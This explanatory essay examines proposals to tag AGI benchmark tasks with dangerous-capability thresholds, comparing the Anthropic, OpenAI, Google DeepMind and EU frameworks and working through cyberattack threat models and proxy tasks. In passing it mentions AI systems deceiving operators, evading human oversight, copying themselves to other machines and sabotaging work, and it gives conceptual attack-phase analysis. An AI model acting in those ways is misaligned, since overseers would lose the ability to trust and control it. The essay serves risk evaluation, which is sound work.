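# Tagging tasks in AGI benchmarks with dangerous-capability levels

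## The proposal and the inferences it needs

A capability benchmark is a set of problems, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare what different AI systems can do. Each problem is called a task, or item. Some tasks are exam questions with one right answer. Others require the system to repair software or find its way through a computer network, and a program checks whether it succeeded. An AGI (artificial general intelligence) benchmark has the wider aim of measuring how general and how strong a system's abilities are compared with people's. AGI means, roughly, an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks.

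Developers also test their models for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could enable severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They do this to learn whether a model needs stronger protection before anyone uses it. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind suggested combining these tests with AGI benchmarks. Some benchmark tasks would in effect carry a tag linking them to a dangerous capability or to a level of that capability, so that anyone measuring a system's general ability would also learn which risks and precautions came with it.

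### What "Levels of AGI" proposed

The suggestion comes from one sentence in "Position: Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. Most of the paper is about how to define AGI. It reviews nine existing definitions, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, and concludes that a scale would be better than a single threshold. The scale is meant to measure what a system can do, regardless of its inner workings, and to measure its potential, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

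The scale has two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it does that well. Crossing them gives a matrix, here with some of the example systems that Morris and colleagues placed in it:

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software, compilers | people doing piecework online, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
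| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | not yet achieved |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | not yet achieved |
| 4, Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | not yet achieved |
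| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | not yet achieved |

The right-hand column records a judgement made in September 2023 and does not describe current models. Above the Emerging level, the percentiles are relative to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's written English is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. This matters for dangerous capabilities, because a virology task would compare the system with virologists.

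To earn a general rating, a system must perform at the given level on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on a few. Morris and colleagues thought that the language models of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so they rated the models Emerging AGI overall.

They described a benchmark but did not build one, writing that the job was too complex and needed people from many organisations and disciplines. The benchmark would be a broad suite of cognitive tasks, including tests of whether a system can learn new skills and ask for help when appropriate. Some tasks would be open-ended, and people would have to judge those by hand. It should be a "living" benchmark, with an agreed way of adding new tasks. They left open how many tasks a system must pass at a level to earn that level, but guessed a very high percentage,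 though probably short of 100%.

### The sentence about safety levels

In Section 6.1 of the paper, Morris and colleagues expect different dangers at different levels. Below Expert AGI, risks come mostly from people misusing a system, by accident or on purpose. Expert AGI brings job displacement and economic disruption. The most serious concerns, such as a system that deceives its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal, apply mainly to the two highest levels. This is a sketch, and they call for a fuller analysis of the risks at each level.

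They then ask whether an AGI benchmark should test for dangerous capabilities, naming deception, persuasion and advanced biochemistry. They call the matter controversial, and the one objection they spell out is that malicious actors could use a public test to optimise for these abilities. They still lean towards including the tests, because they think most such skills are dual use, with good applications as well as harmful ones, and a benchmark without them would miss part of what a capable system can do. However, if a skill is dual use, a high score on it is not yet evidence of danger. To reduce the risk of running the tests, they propose sandboxing, or confining the system to a closed environment where its actions have no outside effect. Their definition of AGI concerns potential, so nobody has to release a system to rate it.

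Sandboxing suits computer tasks better than it suits the proposal's three examples. A persuasion test needs a person for the model to persuade, and a written answer about biochemistry is just as hazardous if a tester takes it out of the sandbox.

Anthropic had just published a policy that graded AI systems by AI Safety Level, or ASL. At the end of the section, Morris and colleagues suggest that any AGI benchmark include "items matched to ASL capabilities", which would connect points in their matrix to "specific risks and mitigations". They don't say who would do the matching or how.

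The scale they had in mind was days or weeks old. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September 2023 and modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. The policy was aimed at large-scale devastation caused either by people misusing a model or by a model acting autonomously against its designers' intent. ASL-1 meant no meaningful catastrophic risk; the explainer *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?* gives a chess program and a language model from 2018 as examples. ASL-2 covered systems that showed early signs of dangerous capabilities, including the leading generative models of 2023. ASL-3 meant a substantially increased risk. Cujobay's *Anthropic Introduces Responsible Scaling Policy for AI Systems* (2023) noted that ASL-4 and beyond were still undefined.

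A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards, such as securing a model's files against theft, filtering users' requests or restricting access. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* singled out the company's commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for the relevant level. Later versions, starting with the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), changed what the levels refer to.

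In 2023, the scale the proposal borrowed defined only one level above existing models, so a tag could have separated ASL-2 from ASL-3 but not any higher levels.

The proposal also leaves open how to report results on the tagged tasks. Suppose an AGI benchmark has 1,000 tasks, 20 of them tagged, and a level requires a score of 95%. A system that fails all 20 can still score 98% and earn the level, while a more worrying system that solves all 20 and little else earns no level. If the tagged tasks only count toward the total, the tags do not link the AGI level to risk. Testers would have to report the tagged results separately, next to the general rating, and any judgment about risk would then rest almost entirely on those results rather than on the AGI level. Morris and colleagues come close to this point when they remark that the order in which a system acquires skills may matter for safety,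 and give the example of strong chemical engineering arriving before strong ethical reasoning.

### What later AGI measures did with the idea

In March 2026, Google DeepMind returned to the subject with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include three from the 2023 paper. It divides general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic, including perception, memory, reasoning and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Testers would give a system many tasks for each faculty and give the same tasks to a large sample of people. They would keep the tasks private so that no developer could train on them, and have an independent party audit the results. The resulting profile would show what share of the sample the system beats on each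 faculty.

The framework barely covers dangerous capabilities. Burnell and colleagues leave out a system's propensities (what it tends to do, as opposed to what it can do) and tests of complete workflows in a particular deployment, though they call both important. Deception and persuasion appear again in the appendix, under social skills, with a note that each could be considered harmful depending on the context. Neither entry includes a task, a capability threshold or a safeguard.

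The choice of human sample makes it harder to add such tasks later. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative group of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whereas the 2023 paper compared systems with people who have the skill being tested. The broad sample is sensible for memory or attention, but thresholds for dangerous capabilities usually concern what specialists can do. It would be close to useless for virology, because nearly everyone in the group would fail, and a model could outscore 99% of them while knowing less than a graduate student.

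*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach but comes no closer to the proposal. It defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its structure comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from more than a century of test data. Ten components, from general knowledge to speed, count for 10% each. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

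None of the tasks in the paper or its ten appendices refers to a dangerous capability or a threshold, and the scoring rules leave the measure far from supplying one. Science is worth two points out of a hundred. A model earns both by showing proficiency in two of physics, chemistry and biology, so it could reach a perfect AGI score with no biology. A top mark in the Advanced Placement exam, which American secondary-school pupils take, is sufficient for each subject if the model has not simply memorised the answers. No component is devoted to programming.

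Hendrycks and colleagues define dangerous systems separately from AGI. "Pandemic AI" can engineer and produce pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI" can plan and carry out complex campaigns against critical infrastructure. Alongside the first definition they cite a virology test and a benchmark on malicious use, neither of which counts towards the AGI score. They hold that such strategically relevant systems may arrive before or after AGI. This is a conceptual claim, and the paper offers no data for it. If it is right, no fixed table can match general capability levels to risks, and each new model would need its own dangerous-capability results.

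Two frameworks are too few to represent the field, but one of them comes from the laboratory that made the suggestion, and that framework does not follow it. Burnell and colleagues give no reason. Perhaps breaking into a power company does not fit easily into a list of mental faculties, because it requires planning, memory and problem solving together, along with a great deal of specialist knowledge.

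### Four inferences

Anyone who built the tagged benchmark would need four inferences to get from a test result to a protective measure: from task result to capability, from capability to threshold, from threshold to risk, and from risk to safeguard. Each can fail while the other three hold. If each were right 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would be right only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The 80% figure is invented, and real errors are unlikely to be independent, but even a very good set of tasks cannot make up for a bad threshold.

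An invented task illustrates the steps. A sandbox holds the network of a fictional firm with twelve computers. The model receives an ordinary employee's login and must copy a file from a backup server that the employee is not allowed to open. The task is tagged "cyber: breaks into company networks without expert help". Under the developer's policy, also invented, a model that can do this to a well-defended firm needs tighter security around its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a filter on requests. The model gets the file in seven out of ten attempts.

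**From task result to capability.** Seven successes show only what the model did on twelve simulated computers. The model may have seen a published solution to a similar exercise in training, or the designers may have carelessly left an administrator's password in a text file. Burnell and colleagues list three sources of uncertainty in any such score: the quality of the tasks, whether the tasks isolate the ability being tested, and the randomness of the systems themselves. Only the randomness is easy to quantify. With seven successes in ten, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 35% to 93%.

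A low score needs just as much care. If the model had failed all ten times, its true success rate could still be one in four, which may be enough for an attacker who can try again. The model may also have refused to take part, or the testers may have given it a poor harness (the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions). Bringing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. In the 2023 paper, Morris and colleagues observed that DALL-E 2 was an Expert system in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users could not write good prompts, and they concluded that benchmarks should approximate deployed performance. That advice suits ordinary products better than dangerous ones, because the user who matters in a break-in is the one who writes very good prompts.

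**From capability to threshold.** Even if the model can work its way through small, undefended networks, the policy's threshold refers to a well-defended firm, which would have thousands of machines and a security team watching for odd logins at all hours. The sandbox exercise is a proxy task, a safe or simplified stand-in for the harmful one, so somebody has to judge how much of the difficulty it leaves out. Somebody also has to choose a cut score, the result that counts as reaching the threshold, such as seven successes in ten on this task or one success on each of thirty harder ones. Morris and colleagues could not settle the equivalent question for general ability, where less depends on the answer.

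**From threshold to risk.** A model above the threshold raises the risk only if someone can do more damage with it than without it, a difference called uplift. Uplift depends on the threat model, which describes who might cause harm and by what steps. A criminal gang that already breaks into firms gains little if its main difficulty is collecting ransom money without being caught. An untrained teenager might gain a great deal. Meanwhile, a firm's security team might use the same model to find the vulnerability first. Morris and colleagues write that interface, task, scenario and end-user all have a substantial bearing on risk, but a benchmark of tasks contains almost none of that information.

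**From risk to safeguard.** If the likely attacker is the teenager, tighter security around the weights will not stop him, because he can rent the model through the same website as everyone else. The request filter might stop him, but it would also turn away some security staff with legitimate reasons for asking. If the likely attacker is a foreign intelligence service that would copy the weights and run the model on its own machines, the filter does nothing. The tag leads to the same two safeguards in both cases, so the developer would need separate evidence that either one works against the attacker it has in mind.

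A cautious developer can avoid these inferences by adopting the safeguards as soon as the model passes the task, without claiming to know that the risk has risen. This policy is defensible while the safeguards impose little burden, but it gets harder to defend as the burden grows. Pausing a model's development, which Anthropic contemplated in its first policy, is about as burdensome as a safeguard can be.

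## Choosing the levels that the tags refer to

The network task and the policy behind its tag were both invented. For a real benchmark, four published schemes are the obvious candidates for supplying the levels. Three belong to developers: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The fourth is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

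A threshold in these documents may concern what a model can do, how much it helps a particular kind of person, or how much harm follows. A benchmark task tests an ability, so a model's results on it are fairly direct evidence about ability thresholds but much weaker evidence about thresholds for help or harm.

### What became of the AI Safety Levels

When Morris and colleagues suggested items matched to ASL capabilities, an ASL described both a kind of model and the protection it needed, which made it look convenient as a tag. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the company's original policy as a set of if-then commitments, under which stricter safeguards should follow if a model exceeded certain capability levels.

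In version 2.0, of October 2024, Anthropic kept the term ASL for groups of safeguards and called the capability levels that require them Capability Thresholds. The announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, listed two thresholds: doing complex AI research independently, and giving meaningful help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Strictly speaking, ASLs no longer defined capabilities that tasks could be matched to.

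Anthropic also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it did so because such tests might miss emerging risks or be too conservative, and because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. A benchmark of tagged tasks is a test fixed in advance, so about a year after the proposal borrowed Anthropic's scale, Anthropic had moved away from the method the proposal needed.

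In March 2025, in version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define evaluations for the next AI Safety Level (ASL) by the time it developed models at the current one. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A single level can't describe a model that is close to a threshold in biology but far from one in AI research.

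Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 as version 3.0. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and lists four thresholds in a table: non-novel chemical or biological weapons, novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. ASLs are now only names for protections that Anthropic already maintains. Anthropic found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" for future capabilities and prefers to describe the argument that a developer should be able to make about its risks. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the policy ultimately depends on trust in the company, because it is built on flexibility and strong arguments and the company can change it at any time.

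Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, call the two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, though the policy itself does not use those labels. CB-1 applies to AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

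CB-2 applies to systems that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" whose scarcity now stands in the way of novel weapons. Footnotes make this more definite. The users might be a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top universities, and the specialists whom the model replaces might number in the hundreds. The harm would be comparable to COVID-19 or worse, and the baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. CB-2 is first stated in terms of ability, but it is also about uplift, because the test is whether a team with the model could do work for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of those specialists.

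Anthropic plans to maintain its ASL-3 protections for CB-1 and to apply protections at least as strong, over a wider set of uses, for CB-2. An "ASL-3" tag would therefore no longer distinguish a task that an undergraduate finds hard from one that only a few hundred people can do.

Version 3.4 has no cyber threshold. The closest row, on misaligned systems, covers sabotage by a model that people rely on heavily, at first mainly inside AI companies. The model must have some capacity for autonomous operation and subterfuge, and one that breaks into networks probably has some of both. But the row does not cover a criminal using the model to rob a firm.

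### Thresholds at OpenAI, at Google DeepMind and in the EU Code

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* announced the framework's second version on 15 April 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that the new version tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and puts less well understood areas in a separate research category. Each tracked area has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before a High model is released and while a Critical model is still in development.

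A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field, and "counterfactual" means compared with what that person could do with 2021 tools. This uplift threshold is close to CB-1, although OpenAI's baseline predates ChatGPT.

The cyber thresholds describe what a model can do. High means that the model removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating an entire attack on a "reasonably hardened" target. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains in plain terms that a model at Critical can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step. On 1 September 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at that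 level.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 text, calls the High cyber threshold vague. It also objects to the word "automating", because a model might help human attackers enormously long before it could replace them. This good objection applies equally to any benchmark task that a model does alone. The critique also says the Critical threshold sounds extremely high, but OpenAI had a model at that level less than seventeen months after publishing the threshold.

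The framework may soon change. OpenAI promised to "evolve" it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) and wrote that it needed an approach extending beyond the current one. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already in progress. OpenAI still used the old Critical threshold for Astra two weeks later, and had apparently not published a replacement by the start of December 2026.

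By 2026, OpenAI's leaders were proposing shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also measures general capability, so limits based on it would not provide a biological or cyber level for the tags.

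Google DeepMind calls its levels Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reaches the CBRN level if it gives actors with low to medium resources uplift, in reference scenarios, that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale". It reaches the cyber level if it provides enough uplift with high-impact cyberattacks to result in additional expected harm at that scale. Both thresholds depend on the harm that results from the uplift, so anyone applying them has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how many more would succeed with the model, and how bad the results would be.

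The EU Code, published by the European Commission in July 2025, names four systemic risks: CBRN attacks and accidents, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. It also lists model capabilities and propensities that developers should consider as sources of risk. The capabilities include offensive cyber skills, CBRN skills, deception, long-term planning, evading human oversight and automating AI research. The propensities include misalignment with human intent, a tendency to hallucinate, discriminatory bias and collusion with other AI systems. A benchmark of what a model can do, like the one Burnell and colleagues designed, covers only the capabilities.

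A tag taken from the Code would give a task's subject but not its level, because the Code's biological and cyber entries describe outcomes and have no levels. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines cyber offence almost as the Code does, as "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems", for example by significantly lowering barriers for malicious actors or increasing their potential impact. The CBRN entry is similar but covers weapons and dangerous materials. Each signatory has to set its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and refer to capabilities.

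Morris and colleagues named persuasion as one of three dangerous capabilities, but the schemes differ on whether to cover it. The EU Code includes harmful manipulation among its four risks, and Google DeepMind added a level for it in September 2025. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework but dropped it from the second, and Anthropic's table has no row for it.

### One network attack under each scheme

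In the invented task from earlier, a model copies a forbidden file from a network of twelve computers. Nobody helps the model or defends the network. Suppose the model now succeeds every time.

| Scheme | Where the task fits | What a success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | No cyber threshold. The task has a remote bearing on misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Whether cyber misuse has reached any level; whether the model could carry out sabotage unnoticed |
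| OpenAI, second version (April 2025) | High | Whether the model could do the same to a reasonably hardened target. The task is no evidence for Critical, because it requires no unknown flaw |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | The cyber uplift level, weakly | How much real attackers would gain, and how much more harm they would do |
| EU Code (July 2025) | Offensive cyber capability, under the risk of cyber offence. No level | Which tier applies, since each developer sets its own |

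Version 3.4 covers the catastrophic risks that Anthropic gives the highest priority, and the company deals with other harms in separate policies, so the empty cell in Anthropic's row does not mean that it considers such attacks harmless. But someone who read only the tag would learn that a perfect score on a network attack had no consequence at one developer and was partial evidence for a High rating at another.

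Under OpenAI's scheme, success would be better evidence for High if the designers made the task harder by adding a security team that watches the logs and shuts out intruders. If the only way in were an unreported flaw in software as well protected as a bank's, success would be some evidence for Critical, though that threshold requires success against many such systems.

No similar change would show whether a model has reached Google DeepMind's threshold. To measure uplift, testers would have to recruit people, give the model to some of them and compare the two groups, and they would still need to estimate the harm. Such an experiment would not fit among a thousand tasks that a program scores automatically.

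### How little of this is measurable

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Among other things, they looked for a risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. As a hypothetical example, a company might write that it accepts at most a one-in-a-million chance per year that its model contributes to an attack killing a thousand people.

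All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining such tolerances. Many thresholds depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition, numerical or verbal. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement and reflect what companies wrote rather than what they do. Anthropic has also replaced the policy that scored 34%. Still, the thresholds above use the same kind of language, such as "significantly help", "reasonably hardened" and "severe scale". Two careful people applying OpenAI's High threshold could disagree about whether the same network is reasonably hardened.

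Numbers do not necessarily make a threshold easier to use. Anthropic's threshold for automated research has more of them than its other three. A model can reach it by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or through a doubling in the pace of AI progress to which AI itself plausibly contributes substantially. In Anthropic's example, better algorithms and more computing power normally multiply the effective scale of training by 9 in a year, so doubled progress would fit two years' growth into one and multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81.

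Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays constant. Anthropic also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### What a rewrite does to old tags

When a developer rewrites its framework, a benchmark's tasks and past scores are as good as before, but its tags may no longer match the framework's levels. Suppose that in late 2023 a tester tagged a group of tasks "ASL-3" because they tested autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself to other machines and keep itself running. Those tags would have become wrong in October 2024, when Anthropic demoted that threshold to a checkpoint, which leads to more testing but not automatically to stronger safeguards.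 Anthropic had concluded that these abilities, at the level it first considered, did not call for ASL-3 measures.

A developer can change or drop a level very soon after somebody relies on it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerned automating entry-level research work. It added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect two weeks later, and the current table has no threshold for entry-level research. A score on tasks tagged "AI R&D-4" would now need a note explaining that the tag refers to a former threshold.

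Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a cyber level for models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with a limited security posture. That level nearly describes the twelve-computer task and was the best match for it in any of these schemes. The September 2025 version removed it, leaving uplift as the only cyber level.

Other revisions are harder to notice because the name stays the same. In May 2026, Anthropic reworded its novel-weapons threshold to match the threat it had in mind more closely. A tag assigned for that threshold in April would still have looked current after the change. Anthropic does keep a public changelog, though, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the change. Stelling and colleagues note that without such logs, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has adapted a commitment or weakened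 it.

Anthropic put nine versions of its policy into effect between September 2023 and July 2026. Five took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and four of those changed the wording of at least one threshold. If a benchmark compared models over even one year, readers could mistake a change in definition for an improvement in the models.

### Tagging with a plain capability instead

The alternative is to tag each task with what it tests, in ordinary words, and keep a separate, dated table linking those descriptions to each framework. The network task might have the tag "takes restricted files from an undefended company network, starting from an ordinary login, without human help". The table would contain the exact wording of the relevant OpenAI threshold, its version and date, and a judgement that the task is partial evidence for High.

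Tagging directly with a framework's level is simpler, and it is probably enough for a developer that tests only its own models. The tag also refers to a commitment that the developer has made in public and may have to answer for, whereas a benchmark maker's own phrase about undefended networks binds nobody. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. California's SB-53 requires each large developer to publish a framework and provides for fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

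The first argument for plain tags is that they take less work. If a benchmark has 200 tagged tasks and uses four schemes, tagging each task directly with the schemes' levels requires 800 judgements. If the tasks cover 15 plain capabilities, the maintainers make 200 judgements about what the tasks test and another 60 to link the capabilities to the schemes. When one company rewrites its thresholds, they review 15 entries instead of 200 tags. These figures are made up, but a benchmark will usually have many more tasks than capabilities.

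Plain tags also let the maintainers reinterpret old results. If Anthropic introduced a cyber threshold next year, they could compare it with network results from 2025 without rerunning the older models, many of which might no longer be available. The maintainers could also show that two developers treat the same ability differently, which a single level in the tag would hide.

Even with the table, someone still has to make the difficult judgement of whether an undefended network is any evidence about a hardened one. The maintainers may also lose interest or funding and stop updating the table. But readers can see how old the table is if it has a date on it, while an "ASL-3" tag from 2023 looks the same as one from 2026.

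A more serious problem is that a plain description may omit the detail that a later threshold depends on. The tag "network attacks", for example, would not distinguish between OpenAI's High and Critical levels, and the maintainers would have to reopen every task to find out which ones included defenders. From the start, they can record for each task what access the model begins with, whether anyone defends the system, whether a person helps, and whether success requires an unknown flaw. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because they will not foresee every distinction that a future framework makes.

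The plain tag with a dated table is better for a benchmark that covers several developers' models over several years. It gives up some of what Morris and colleagues wanted, since readers have to consult a second document to find a task's risk level, and sometimes there won't be one. For example, Anthropic's entry for the network task would currently read "no cyber threshold, version 3.4, 8 July 2026".

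## Turning a threshold into test tasks

The tag "takes restricted files from an undefended company network" describes an existing task, but designers writing tasks for a threshold start from a sentence in a policy, such as OpenAI's about helping novices create known biological threats. They have to turn that sentence into problems that a program or an examiner can score. To do this, they describe who would do the harm and how, split the attack into steps, find the steps that stop attackers today, and write a safe proxy task for each of those.

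### From a threat model to a proxy task

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through this procedure for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The nuclear and aviation industries already use safety cases. The template covers the simplest kind for an AI model, an inability argument, in which the developer claims that the model could not do the harm even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues ran no tests, so the template guides the reasoning but does not assess any model.

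The threat models each combine an attacker, a method and a target. Attackers range from novices without technical skills to well-funded states, and targets range from poorly defended systems to hardened national infrastructure. In the worked example, a "technical non-expert" uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer must show that the model can't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice".

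Even five kinds of attacker, five methods and four targets would make 100 combinations. Goemans and colleagues therefore want developers to test at least the easiest ones, because a model that can't help with a basic attack is unlikely to help with an advanced one. This saves work, but it assumes that the same tasks are easy for models and people. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cautions in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but has no trouble with others that people find hard. A model could therefore fail a beginner's exercise and still find a flaw that most professionals would miss.

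The worked example needs two abilities, finding a flaw and exploiting it, and each has its own set of capture-the-flag challenges, or CTFs. In a CTF, the designers hide a short string of characters, the flag, in a computer system, and the player has to break in to read it. Scoring is easy because the player either has the string or doesn't. In a task on finding flaws, the player might just have to identify which file in a program contains the flaw.

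The developer then has to defend both the tasks and the passing mark. The tasks must resemble the real steps, or predict success at them, well enough that failing the tasks is evidence that a model can't do the real steps. The passing mark must correspond to what real people can do. Ideally, non-experts and apprentices would attempt the same tasks with only internet search to help them, though volunteers in a study don't have a criminal's motives or practical difficulties.

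Goemans and colleagues also list ways the argument could fail, several of which concern the choice of tasks. A developer eager to release a model has a reason to pick tasks the model does badly on. Adding up scores on separate skills can hide what the model can do by combining them. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so a developer may not know which threat models it has missed.

The earlier twelve-computer task shows why it helps to write down the threat model first. The AI model in that task starts with an ordinary employee's login, which is appropriate if the attacker is a dishonest employee. But an untrained teenager would first have to get a login. That step may well stop him, so the benchmark would need another task to test it.

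### Finding the steps that stop attackers

Goemans and colleagues rely mostly on expert judgement to choose the steps. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind started from records of real attacks. They analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued across more than 20 countries. They used these records and databases of past incidents to choose seven typical kinds of attack, favouring those that were common, damaging and likely to become easier with AI. The seven include phishing, malware and zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about.

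Rodriguez and colleagues divided cyberattacks into the seven phases of the Cyberattack Chain, a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin, and looked for bottlenecks. They studied incident reports and recruited ten offensive-security experts from Google to assess thirteen very damaging attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax breach. The experts estimated how much working time and money a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each phase without AI. The researchers converted the time into dollars and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

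| Phase | What the attacker does | Bottleneck in how many of the 13 attacks | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | gathers information about the target | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponization | prepares the malicious program | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | gets it to the target | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | uses a flaw to make it run | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3.2% |
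| Command and control | directs the infected machines from outside | 3 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | steals, encrypts or destroys data | 5 | 17.6% |

The last figure depends heavily on the SolarWinds attack of 2020 and falls to 11% without it. Given these numbers, a designer who could include only twenty tasks should probably devote more than half of them to reconnaissance and weaponization.

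The numbers are rough, though, because only one or two experts made the initial estimates for each attack. They also apply to skilled professionals, whereas several of the thresholds concern novices. A phase that takes a professional almost no effort, such as setting up a server to control infected machines, could be where a novice gives up. Someone would have to repeat the survey with novices in mind to get numbers for those thresholds.

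Bottlenecks can also change as models improve. Suppose the three phases of an attack take 60, 32 and 8 days. The 8-day phase falls below the 10% line, so it gets no task. If a model then cuts the 60-day phase to 10 days, the whole attack takes 50 days and the 8-day phase accounts for 16% of it. That phase is now a bottleneck, but the benchmark has no task for it. Rodriguez and colleagues intend to keep updating their analysis for reasons like this.

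To test the bottlenecks they had found, the researchers used 50 unpublished CTF tasks from the testing company Pattern Labs. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, limited to 30 commands per task, solved 11 of them: both trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% at operational security (avoiding detection and blame), 30% at developing malware, 11% at gathering information and 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities.

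Those scores are long out of date, but they show why a plain total is a poor summary. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, evasion matters mainly in later phases such as installation and command and control. The experts attributed less than a tenth of an average attack's resources to those two phases combined, so that is the most a model could save by doing both. But an attack that the victim's security team notices on the first day may achieve nothing, however few resources it used.

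### One skill at a time or a whole attack

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, calls tests of this kind bottleneck assessments in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. A bottleneck assessment can show that a model is safe enough because some essential step remains out of reach, but only if the experts picked the right step. In a threat simulation, testers run through a large part of the attack from beginning to end, so they don't have to guess in advance which step is hardest.

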